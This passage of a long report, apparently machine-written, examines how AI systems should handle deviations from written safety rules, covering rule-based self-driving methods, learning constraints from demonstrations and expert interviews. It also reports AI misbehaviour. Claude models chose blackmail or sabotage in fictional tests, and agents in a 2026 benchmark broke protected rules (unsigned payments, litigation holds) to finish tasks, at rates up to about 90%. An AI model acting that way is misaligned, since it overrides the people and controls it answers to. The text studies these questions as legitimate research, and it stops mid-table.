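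Xiao and colleagues turned the idea into a method for steering a car. Their software first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes rules according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as it can. The software can also judge completed drives, failing any path if it can find another that violates the rulebook less. A developer could run recorded human deviations through the same test. It would identify a driver who went further over the line than she needed to, but it would also fail a driver who had a good reason that the rulebook left out.

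### Writing exceptions in advance

Developers can instead write the exceptions into the rules. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, start from a car stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture beside a continuous line. Their program lets the car cross if all of these hold:

- the car has stopped behind another vehicle in its lane;
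- it has waited long enough, which the program records by labelling the driver "Nervous";
- only a line separates it from the next lane;
- the next lane is clear.

They based the rules on the driving experience of people in their laboratory and did not specify how long a driver should wait before crossing. They also assumed that the sensors would correctly report whether the lane was clear. At the blind bend, the sensors could report a clear lane only because they can't detect traffic far enough ahead.

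A companion rule lets the car drive along the sidewalk if that is the only way past. As published, the rule does not require the sidewalk to be empty. A developer would presumably add that condition before using the rule in a car, but the omission shows that people who write exceptions by hand can leave out the safety check, which can also be missing from a log.

More recent work separates the exception from the rule. In a framework by Manas and Paschke, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception lets a car cross it to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. The software can then record that the car broke the base rule but met the conditions of the exception. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) simulates road junctions where monitoring programs record every possible violation. Other programs then check whether an exception applies before treating the violation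 as punishable.

Such an exception may still be the developer's invention. California's three exceptions for double yellow lines don't include a stalled vehicle, so a car using the Manas and Paschke rule there would break the law, even though it clearly recorded its reason.

### Training a driving model on the Highway Code

In the third method, the developer rewards compliance during training instead of blocking or ranking actions while the car is driving. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, using three checks based on the UK's Highway Code. The checks cover driving at a speed that suits the conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

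They first trained a model to copy an expert, then trained it further with this objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[R^{\text{rule}} - \lambda\, R^{\text{imit}}\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\theta^*$ for the best values.
- $R^{\text{rule}}$ is the reward for following the rules. Each rule that applies scores 1 if the action complies and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a bonus of up to 0.05.
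- $R^{\text{imit}}$ is the penalty for departing from the expert, which is the squared difference between the two actions.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Dagda and colleagues set it to 1.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ means the average over the actions that the model chooses.

The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the model follows a rule or copies the expert when he breaks it. Suppose only one rule applies, and the expert breaks it by keeping the throttle fully open. Copying him scores −1. Closing the throttle completely earns 1.05 for compliance and loses 1 for departing from his action, a total of 0.05, so the model learns to comply. If $\lambda$ were 3, the total would be −1.95, and the model would learn to copy him. At the researchers' setting, the model will usually follow a rule rather than the expert, whether or not he had a good reason to break it.

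The expert was a program that drove a car in the CARLA simulator. It followed a route, controlled its speed and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 images from these drives and tested it on about 3,600 others. For each test image, the model proposed the next five actions and software checked them against the rules. The model never drove the car, so the test could not show whether its mistakes would build up.

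The model that only copied the expert passed 92.9% of the checks, and the best version trained with the rule reward passed 97.6%. The largest change was in giving way, where the copying model never slowed down when the check applied and the best version always did. The score for keeping a safe distance rose only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. On icy roads, compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%.

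Dagda and colleagues take the icy-road result as a sign that the expert did not always comply. That may be so, since nothing in their description suggests that the expert slowed down for ice. But the Highway Code only advises drivers to suit their speed to the conditions. The researchers chose the speed that counted as too fast, so a "violation" by the expert may be a fault in how they encoded the rule. An expert driving at 25 miles per hour on ice, for example, would break a limit of 20 but comply with a limit of 30.

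There may not have been any ice either. The researchers describe collecting data in clear and rainy weather, and a separate AI model labelled the road surface from the images and could have mislabelled wet roads as icy. The calculation that predicted the car's movement also ignored tyre slip, so the check compared the car's speed with a number but could not show whether the car would have skidded.

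The first model was also an inaccurate copy of the expert. Its throttle settings differed from the expert's by 47% on average, compared with 19% for the best version after further training, so some of its violations may have been its own mistakes rather than copied from the expert. The results don't include the expert's own pass rate, which would have helped to separate the two.

The study shows that this kind of training can teach a model to satisfy a stated check, at least when the same check is used both to reward the model and to test it. To find out whether the check makes driving safer, a developer could make the simulated road as slippery as ice and measure the speed at which the car can no longer stop in time.

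### The argument for enforcement

The case for making a system follow the written rule rests on three premises:

1. Rules are public, so other people know what to expect from the system.
2. Rules are checkable, so a developer or regulator can tell whether the system complies.
3. Rules carry lessons from past accidents that the log doesn't contain.

The first premise is true of traffic law. A pedestrian can find out that cars must stop at a red light and rely on it. But the system follows the developer's encoding of the law, which people outside the company may never see. Manas and colleagues mention one encoding that tolerates speeds 5% over the limit, to match how police enforce it. A car using it could drive at 31.5 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone. Developers could fix this by publishing their thresholds and priorities. The premise is weaker for hospitals and refineries, where patients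 and neighbours seldom see the written procedures.

Whether a rule can be checked depends on its wording. According to Sartor and colleagues, the Highway Code's "MUST" rules come directly from law, whereas most of the others describe what a good driver should do and are harder to encode. One "MUST" rule requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, and a camera can establish whether a car did. The same rule also includes an instruction to wait for a safe gap, and somebody has to decide how long that is.

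German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance from the car in front. Maierhofer and colleagues quantified this using court rulings and a common rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 79 feet, compared with 132 feet under the American three-second rule.

Other developers base the number on how people drive. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of recorded lane changes to work out how far a car normally moves sideways before it interferes with others, and set the limit accordingly. This is a reasonable way to interpret a vague rule, but it brings drivers' habits back into a system that was supposed to follow the law instead. If most drivers leave too little room, the limit will allow too little room as well.

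The third premise gives the strongest reason for enforcement. A single plant's log can look reassuring for years while the risk stays high, as happened with the Texas City startups. The people who write a rule can also draw on accidents at other plants and on engineering calculations. Similarly, a self-driving car could pass many stopped school buses before a child ran out from behind one, but a car that follows the rule will stop even if it has never encountered that situation.

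Not every rule contains such a lesson, though. BP's documents gave the wrong pressure limit for the tower at Texas City, and the emergency procedure on Piper Alpha sent workers into the path of the fire. Written rules, like logs, also often leave out the reasons for the actions they describe. Before relying on the third premise, a developer should find out what the rule was meant to prevent and whether the system will face the same hazard.

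Where the premises hold, the written rule is a good default. But they don't show that a system should follow the rule in situations its authors never considered. That conclusion also requires the premise that stopping is safer than deviating when the rule doesn't fit.

Microsoft has drafted a similar principle for its own AI models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company's 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, also from September 2026, adds that the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

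In rulebook terms, Microsoft's principle ranks every rule above finishing the job. This suits a coding agent with a faulty test, because if the agent gives up, little is lost beyond the time spent, and someone learns that the test is wrong. It suits physical work less well, because stopping halfway can be dangerous. A car that stops dead for a small branch may be hit from behind, and a half-filled distillation tower may still be unsafe after the controller stops issuing commands. A developer who applies the principle to such equipment therefore has to specify a safe way to fail, such as pulling over or shutting down in a set order.

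### When full compliance stops the work

Even where stopping is safe, the system may stop too often to be useful. Manas and colleagues describe a car at a four-way stop that never edges forward. Human drivers expect some assertiveness there, so the car might wait indefinitely. People may also take advantage of a car they know will always give way. Morignot and Nashashibi mention that during trials of a driverless bus in La Rochelle in 2011, children amused themselves by stepping in front of it.

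Workers have long used the same effect deliberately in disputes. In a *work-to-rule*, employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more, and the work slows down or stops. Britain's railway unions did this in April 1972 in a dispute over pay, and badly disrupted train services. Their members were also refusing overtime, so strict compliance was not the only cause.

The government took the unions to court, and the Court of Appeal decided that the railway workers had broken their contracts. Lord Justice Roskill held that an employee must not obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the system he is paid to run. An AI system that enforces a procedure to the letter has no such duty unless its developer builds one in.

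These disputes probably exaggerate how much harm full compliance would do, because workers who want to cause delay can choose the slowest reading of every rule, while a developer can choose the most workable one. But they do show that an organisation may depend on deviations without admitting it. If a hospital replaced its nurses' judgement with software that refused every dose without a successful scan, chewed wristbands and dead batteries would delay medicines that nurses now manage to give.

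### Using the stoppages to rewrite the rules

Defenders of enforcement can reply that such delays are useful because they expose bad procedures. When a nurse works around a broken scanner, the patient gets the medicine, but the scanner may stay broken. If a system follows the rule and stops, it leaves a record of which rule stopped it, where, and for how long. If self-driving cars on one street spend hours a week stuck behind delivery trucks, the city has evidence for a loading bay or a different road marking.

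Hale and Borys's *The management of safety rules and procedures* (2013), the second of their two papers on safety rules, sets out how an organisation could act on such evidence. Their framework puts monitoring and changing the rules at the centre of managing them. The people who have to follow a rule should help to write it and, more importantly, keep it up to date, by regularly discussing it with their immediate supervisors and, through them, with technical, safety and legal experts. Hale and Borys proposed the framework for testing in the field.

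This approach takes something from both sides of the disagreement about what rules are for. Workers follow a common rule, as those who see rules as limits would want, but it keeps changing in response to their experience. An AI system would likewise follow the written rule while people continued to revise it.

Automation could weaken that process as well as help it. A machine can record that it waited 300 seconds at a double yellow line, but it can't explain in a meeting that the line made sense before the shops opened. People who used to do the job could, if the organisation still employs some of them and asks. The effect also depends on how the rule is enforced. A filter that stops the car produces a clear event for someone to review, but a model trained on a reward may trade one rule against another without a stoppage for anyone to notice.

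Stoppages also reveal only rules that are too strict. BP's documents set no upper limit for the liquid level in the Texas City tower, so a system that enforced them would never have stopped because the level was too high. To find rules that are too weak, an organisation has to look at near misses and accidents elsewhere.

The reply works better when the company using the system can change the rule itself. A refinery can correct its own startup procedure within weeks if its managers want to. A car company has to ask others to repaint the road or amend California's traffic code, and its passengers will keep waiting behind trucks in the meantime.

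## Inferring the safety reason behind a deviation

A self-driving car that strictly follows California's written rule against crossing the center line waits behind a stopped delivery truck, while one that copies human drivers may pull out at a blind bend. To avoid both outcomes, a developer has to work out what the drivers were guarding against when they crossed the line, and train the system to guard against it too. The evidence can come from driving logs, the drivers themselves, or both.

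### Working backwards to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make recorded behaviour the best choice. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, recommends the inverse method for driving, where examples are plentiful but a good reward is hard to write by hand. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts it with behavioural cloning, which can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. The inverse method tries to identify the features that made the expert's route good, which may also apply elsewhere.

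Most of these methods give the reward a fixed form with adjustable weights. They alternate between finding a good policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights to explain the expert's behaviour better. For the stopped truck, the reward might be

$$R = -w_1 \times (\text{seconds of delay}) - w_2 \times (\text{feet over the line})$$

Suppose the driver goes six feet over the line to avoid a delay of 300 seconds. This is the better choice only if $6w_2$ is less than $300w_1$, so she must count a foot over the line as less bad than 50 seconds of delay. On another day she waits ten seconds for a truck that is about to leave instead of going six feet over, so she must count a foot as worse than about 1.7 seconds. Any value between 1.7 and 50 seconds per foot fits both choices.

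The driver waits the full 300 seconds at the blind bend, and no pair of weights can explain that if she also crossed on the clear road. The developer has to add a third feature, the number of seconds by which the clear road falls short, which was 2.6 at the bend. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay, 10 for each foot over the line and 100 for each missing second of clear road. Crossing at the bend then totals 320 points and waiting totals 300, so the car waits. But if the courier took six minutes instead of five, waiting would total 360 points and the car would pull out. The driver would not cross blind to save one more minute, even though these weights fit every choice in the log.

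### Working backwards to a constraint

*Inverse constraint learning* looks for limits that the expert will not trade away. It usually starts from a known reward, such as a short delay, and asks what constraint would explain why the expert passed up some of it. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use a version that Konwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023. It sets up a game between two training procedures, called players. The policy player earns as much reward as it can within the current constraint:

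$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \hat{c}) \le \delta$$

The constraint player then looks for a constraint that these policies break more than the expert does:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\,J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\,\big]$$

- $k$ counts through $K$ tasks, such as journeys with different destinations, which all share one constraint.
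- $r_k$ is the reward for task $k$.
- $J(\pi, r_k)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, and $J(\pi, c)$ is the total amount by which it breaks constraint $c$.
- $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$, and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's.
- $\hat{c}$ is the current estimate of the constraint, and $\delta$ is the amount of violation allowed.

The full method also averages over the policies from earlier rounds. With the ten trucks from earlier, seven on clear roads and three at blind bends, it would go roughly like this:

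1. The policy player starts with no constraint. Crossing saves time, so it crosses at all ten trucks.
2. The constraint player compares its behaviour with the drivers'. On the clear roads, both crossed seven times. At the bends, the policy crossed three times and the drivers never did.
3. The constraint player marks crossing with a short view as forbidden. In an idealised version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, the score for each situation is the logarithm of the learner's visits divided by the expert's. That gives $\log(7/7) = 0$ for the clear roads and an infinite score for the bends.
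4. The policy player trains again under this constraint, and now waits at the bends.
5. The two repeat these steps until the constraint player can no longer tell the policy from the drivers.

A developer can then use the constraint to correct another controller. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used this approach to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions only as much as safety requires. They give the example of tailgating, a danger that is hard to define but that expert drivers can show how to avoid. In four simulations, including a car-like robot and a small drone, the filter performed about as well as one trained with the correct safety labels.

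Yang and Sibai also point out that if the expert avoids something for a reason unrelated to safety, the method may learn it as a danger. A driver who never takes a certain street because she dislikes its speed bumps would teach the car that the street is forbidden.

### When the expert breaks a known rule

These methods normally assume that the expert obeys the constraint the learner is looking for, but here the driver openly breaks a constraint that everybody knows. If the developer makes the double yellow line an absolute constraint, no permitted policy can match what she did. If the developer leaves the line out, the learner can find some other limit that she respected. Her behaviour then suggests that the written rule is a proxy for another requirement, such as being able to see far enough down the road.

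To test that idea, the developer needs cases where the rule and the proposed reason disagree:

| | Enough clear road | Too little clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Double yellow line | The rule says wait, the reason says cross | Both say wait |
| Broken line, where passing is legal | Both permit crossing | The rule permits crossing, the reason says wait |

The driver's pass across a solid line on a clear road is evidence that the line did not determine her choice. The evidence that she was judging safety would be stronger if she also waited at a broken line when fog hid the oncoming lane, since laziness or impatience could explain the pass but not the wait. A log of only her violations would omit the wait, because waiting there breaks no rule.

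A broken rule may also protect against a danger the expert doesn't know about. At Texas City, inverse constraint learning might correctly infer that operators overfilled the tower to avoid a low level. It would not learn that a high level was dangerous, because the operators let the level get that high in most startups and the method treats whatever experts do as safe. A system that acted on the inferred reason would therefore still flood the tower.

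### Why the log cannot settle the reason

Even when an expert makes no mistakes, several explanations can fit their behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many rewards make the same behaviour the best choice. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any log, because it makes every policy equally good.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the difficulty is worse if the expert can make mistakes. They described behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

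$$\pi = p(R)$$

- $R$ is what the person wants.
- $p$ is how she turns what she wants into actions, including any errors.
- $\pi$ is her policy, the only one of the three that the log gives evidence about.

The same driving log could come from a careful driver who wants to arrive safely or from one who wants to crash and always picks the worst way to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out implausible pairs of goals and reasoning like the second, because some of them are about as simple as the sensible one. The developer has to add assumptions about how people reason and what mistakes they make.

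Some rival explanations are much more plausible, and they matter more in practice. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may have seen that the junction was empty and decided a full stop would add nothing. Or she may think full stops are important but have been too tired to make one. The system should learn from her judgment in the first case and avoid copying her mistake in the second, but the log may be the same for both.

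Constraints have the same problem. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods therefore usually look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations likely, and have to take shortcuts because there are too many combinations to check. But in the earlier example, where every truck that drivers passed had its hazard lights flashing, "clear road" and "flashing lights" are equally small explanations. Recording more passes with the lights on wouldn't help the learner choose between them, but a single pass on a clear road without flashing lights would. If the log doesn't record the driver's view of the road, the learner can't identify a clear road as the reason.

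### Why a learned limit depends on the expert's equipment

Qadri and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which the expert it learned from could no longer avoid the danger, not just the danger itself. In their example, a driver is crossing a forest and the danger is hitting a tree. The learned constraint also covers places where the car has not yet hit the tree but is too close, at its current speed, to miss it.

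A driver who never hits a tree must also never enter a state from which hitting one is certain. Avoiding the trees and avoiding those states therefore produce the same log, so no one can tell from the log which of the two the driver is doing. The full proof also assumes a perfect learning algorithm and demonstrations that cover every safe state.

The researchers then tested how closely an imperfect learner comes to this. They simulated an agile car and a sluggish one driving around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and destination. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the set of doomed states they had calculated from the physics, and the set was larger for the sluggish car. The errors came partly from places the demonstrations seldom covered.

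Braking shows why this matters. The distance a vehicle needs to stop, once the brakes are on, is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

- $d$ is the stopping distance.
- $v$ is the speed.
- $a$ is how hard the vehicle brakes.

At 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs $400/16 = 25$ metres to stop. A truck braking at 4 m/s² needs $400/8 = 50$ metres. Suppose a developer learns from car drivers that they never get within 25 metres of a stationary queue at that speed, and installs this distance as a fixed check in the truck. The truck will start braking 25 metres too late and hit the queue at about 14 metres per second, or 32 miles per hour.

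The same limit is safe if the truck plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes. The cars' limit covers every speed, so the truck must also be going slower at 10 metres and slower still at 5. Planning ahead would show that the truck can stay within the limit all the way to the queue only if it starts braking at 50 metres. Qadri and colleagues reach this result in general for limits learned from an agile system and used in a less agile one. The trucks' limit would be safe for cars but overly cautious, because a car using it would stay 50 metres back when 25 would do.

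A limit learned from people also includes their reaction time. A driver who takes one second to react covers 20 metres before she brakes, so a limit learned from her may be 45 metres rather than 25. A system that reacts in a tenth of a second would cover only two metres before braking. Skill also affects the limit, since an experienced pilot can recover from situations in which a beginner would crash.

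Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to learn from experts with different equipment and forbid only the states that all of them avoid. This constraint matches the actual danger more closely, but each system would then have to account for its own braking ability when planning. The other is to express the constraint in terms that don't depend on the vehicle. At the stopped truck, the useful limit is enough time to pass and return to the lane, rather than a fixed distance. With oncoming traffic at 30 miles per hour, a car that needs six seconds to pass requires at least 264 feet of clear road, and a loaded van that needs nine seconds requires at least 396.

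### Newer methods and how researchers tested them

Many methods for inferring constraints need examples of unsafe behaviour, or let the system break the constraint while it learns. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that does neither. It first trains a model of how the system moves, using only the expert's safe demonstrations. The model then generates small variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. The expert did not choose these variations, so the method treats them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In simulations, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from stored data, and needed less data.

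This inference works only if the expert was trying to earn the reward. If a driver waits behind a truck because she is early for an appointment, she has passed up a faster journey for a reason unrelated to danger. The method would be more reliable with a racing driver than with a commuter.

*ILCL* (2025) learns constraints written in temporal logic, a formal language that can express the order of events. This suits deviations that are safe only after an earlier check, as in the constraint "do not cross until you have looked". The researchers learned constraints for three tasks, then used them to train policies in new, randomly generated environments, which tests an inferred reason better than repeating the original scene would.

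Papadopoulos and Vouros developed two methods that leave the constraint unstated, so neither produces a reason that a safety engineer could read and dispute. The first, from *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), earns as much reward as it can while staying close to the expert's behaviour. They tested it in a marble maze. The second, from 2026, estimates how safe each situation is from its resemblance to the demonstrations, and teaches the system to return to familiar situations when it strays. They tested it on standard benchmark tasks.

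Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, try to recover what people meant to do from what they did. For each recorded action $a$, their method considers every action $a'$ within a chosen distance $\Delta$ (delta):

$$C(s,a) = \{\,a' : \lVert a - a' \rVert \le \Delta\,\}$$

The method then searches for a policy that chooses confidently in every situation while staying inside these sets. If $\Delta$ is zero, this is ordinary behavioural cloning. As $\Delta$ grows, the method can disregard more of what the person did and fit a simpler pattern.

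Twenty people used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey, and sometimes missed the puck. Robots trained with the new method hit it more often than robots trained with cloning or two other methods. The researchers also used simulated driving and balancing tasks, and 300 recordings in which six people of varying skill moved a can with a robot arm. When they set $\Delta$ too high, the robot lost important details and could do worse than one trained with plain cloning.

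The method assumes that departures from the common pattern are slips. This is reasonable for a missed puck, but justified deviations also depart from the common pattern. With the ten trucks, if $\Delta$ were large enough to cover the difference between crossing and waiting, the method could treat the three waits as failed attempts to cross, even though waiting kept the drivers alive at the bends.

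None of these tests used hospital, plant or repository logs in which experts knowingly broke a rule. *DRIVE* (2025), which infers driving rules from demonstrations, comes closest. In tests on real-world datasets, it improved how well planned paths satisfied the inferred rules. But a path can satisfy an inferred rule even if that rule wasn't why the drivers drove as they did. Checking their reasons requires asking them, because the recordings alone are not enough.

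### Asking the expert

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed a way to do this called the *critical decision method*. The interviewer takes an expert through one difficult incident several times. The expert first tells the story, and then the two build a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what she expected to happen next, what other options she had, and what would have changed her mind.

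Klein's best-known example is a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed. He put it down to a sixth sense. The interview revealed that the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, that the fire did not respond to water, and that it was oddly quiet. He did not know that the house had a basement, where the main fire was burning. A log of his commands would have recorded only a retreat from what looked like a small fire.

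Such interviews are most useful to a developer before training, because they show what the log should record. If drivers say they look for oncoming headlights reflected on a wet road, the developer can check whether the car's cameras detect those reflections. The most valuable question is what would have changed the expert's mind, because the answer is a condition the developer can test.

But people also invent reasons afterwards without meaning to deceive anyone. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had any effect. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not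 notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen that face.

A worker who broke a rule has a further motive to come up with a good reason, since the true one may get her disciplined. An interviewer can reduce the risk of an invented reason by asking about the moment itself ("What could you see?") before asking for a justification, and by promising that the answers will not reach the worker's manager. The developer can also check the answers against the log. If a driver says that she never crosses without six seconds of clear road, the log should show no crossings with less than that. Better still, the developer can show her new scenes and see whether her stated reason predicts what she does, since a reason invented to explain one incident may not fit others.

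### Whether training on reasons works better

Once a developer has good explanations for the workers' actions, it can include them in the training data alongside the actions. Two studies of language models compare training on both with training on the actions alone.

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people in the United States whether they would make exceptions to a stated policy in ten everyday situations. In one, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, but the shop charges $10.01. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on either the yes-or-no answers alone or the full explanations. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between how often each model refused an exception and how often people did.

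| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Full explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Full explanations, tested on other situations | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, explanations worked much better than yes-or-no answers, even though the researchers used only 50 explanations per situation, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. For Google's Gemini, yes-or-no answers did slightly better. Explanations carried over to new situations in both models, but the table has no such test for yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show that explanations transfer better. The study also measured agreement with ordinary people, who may not know when an exception is safe.

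*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Older Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that offered a harmful way to reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Researchers at Anthropic trained it on about 10,000 stories similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the stories also explained its values and its reasons for acting, the rate fell to about 3%.

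They then tried examples unlike the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice that follows Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like stories, and the model did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

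This method adds an account of good behaviour to the answer, whereas inoculation prompting adds one of bad behaviour to the request. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best. They say they don't fully understand why, and that their tests cover only certain kinds of misconduct.

Their result is of limited direct use for deviations because the model learned reasons for following rules. The most successful instruction for producing the explained stories told the assistant to oppose "deviating from established guidelines and regulations", and to leave the final decision to humans when a rule seemed unjust. Neither this study nor the one on exceptions trained a system on skilled workers' reasons for breaking a safety rule and then tested it in a different kind of work.

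There is also evidence that general lessons can fail to carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the last stages of training. The effects showed up in tests that resembled the documents but tended to disappear after the models learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the two groups scored about the same. Kutasov and colleagues, however, had found that the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through later training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for another system.

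### Removing the condition that justified the deviation

A system can state a good reason but act on something else. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to weigh consequences, it still refused to buy the flour at $10.01, arguing that the extra cent might upset the friend. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

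A developer can instead test the reason through behaviour. The test is to remove the condition that justified the deviation, leave everything else alone, and see whether the system returns to the written rule. The developer should also change something that ought not to matter. For the stopped truck, this gives four scenes on a road with a double yellow line:

| Scene | Copied the crossing | Learned "flashing lights" | Learned "enough clear road" |
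|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, lights on | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Clear road, lights off | Crosses | Waits | Crosses |
| Short view, lights on | Crosses | Crosses | Waits |
| Short view, lights off | Crosses | Waits | Waits |

All three systems behave the same way in the first scene, which may be the only one in the log. In the last scene, the system that learned the wrong reason waits as it should, so a developer who only tested changing both conditions at once would pass it. Only the two middle scenes show whether a system is relying on the flashing lights or on there being enough clear road.

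The developer should shorten the view in several ways, such as with a bend, a hedge, fog or a parked van. If the system waits only at bends, it has learned to respond to the shape of the road rather than how far it can see. Shortening the view gradually also helps. If the car needs six seconds to pass, it should cross with 500 feet of clear road and stop crossing at some point before the view shrinks to 264 feet. If it crosses at 450 feet, waits at 400 and crosses again at 350, something other than the view is affecting its decision.

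People's answers in the exceptions study changed gradually in this way. About 91% refused a delivery 15 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but about 60% accepted one a hundredth of a mile outside. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also checked whether their fine-tuned models had simply learned to refuse less often, and concluded that they had not. A developer needs the same check, because a system can deviate as often as the experts but in the wrong cases, as the doctor's clone did.

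Even if the car waits in all of 30 short-view scenes, the calculation used for the Texas City startups still gives an upper bound of nearly 10% on how often it would cross in such scenes. The car would have to wait in all of about 300 scenes to lower that bound to 1%. Developers can run that many in a simulator, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

Some deviations have more than one justification. A nurse may skip a scan because the medicine is urgent and because the scanner is broken. If the medicine stops being urgent, she still can't scan it, so a system that still skips the scan has not necessarily learned the wrong reason. The developer has to test the system with each condition removed separately and then with both removed, and expect it to follow the rule only when no justification remains.

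The test can also show that the operators' reason was never good enough. In a simulation of the Texas City tower, a developer could first stop the level from swinging. A system that overfilled only to protect the furnace should then return to the 50% level in the written procedure, while one that had copied the habit would keep overfilling. The developer could next let the level swing again but make the level instrument unreliable. Overfilling would then be dangerous even if it protected the furnace, but a system that had learned only the operators' reason would still overfill.

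## What AI agents do when a written rule blocks their task

Companies now give whole office tasks to AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use work software for long periods without a person approving each step. Sometimes an agent can't finish its task without breaking a written rule. A skilled worker in that position might break the rule, but only after checking that it was safe, and she might tell someone afterwards. Tests by several groups in late 2026 give some idea of whether agents use similar discretion.

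### Ninety-seven tasks that a rule blocks

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) simulates five companies, a regional health system and a public university, each with staff, internal documents, chat and work software. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent an ordinary assignment and leaves. The agent can complete it only by acting on something that a rule protects, such as a payment that lacks a signature, mailboxes under a litigation hold or another team's running job. The user has no authority to lift the rule, so the agent must either leave the task slightly unfinished and report back, or break the rule.

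Each scenario has three versions:

- The rule appears in an internal document that the task points to, and the work software shows which items it covers.
- The user states the same rule in the request.
- There is no rule, and the circumstances permit the action. This version shows whether an agent is simply too timid to act.

The researchers ran the first two versions with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the agent had standing instructions to keep working, and the request ended with an instruction not to leave the task unfinished. If the agent stopped early, the software reminded it to continue, up to six times, and labeled each reminder as not coming from the user. The researchers counted a violation if the agent changed the protected item, which their code checked automatically.

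They tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model broke the rule.

| Model | Rule in document | Rule in document, told to persist | Rule from user | Rule from user, told to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8 | 82.0 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.9 | 79.9 | 17.0 | 23.2 |
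| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3 | 76.3 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0 | 72.2 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
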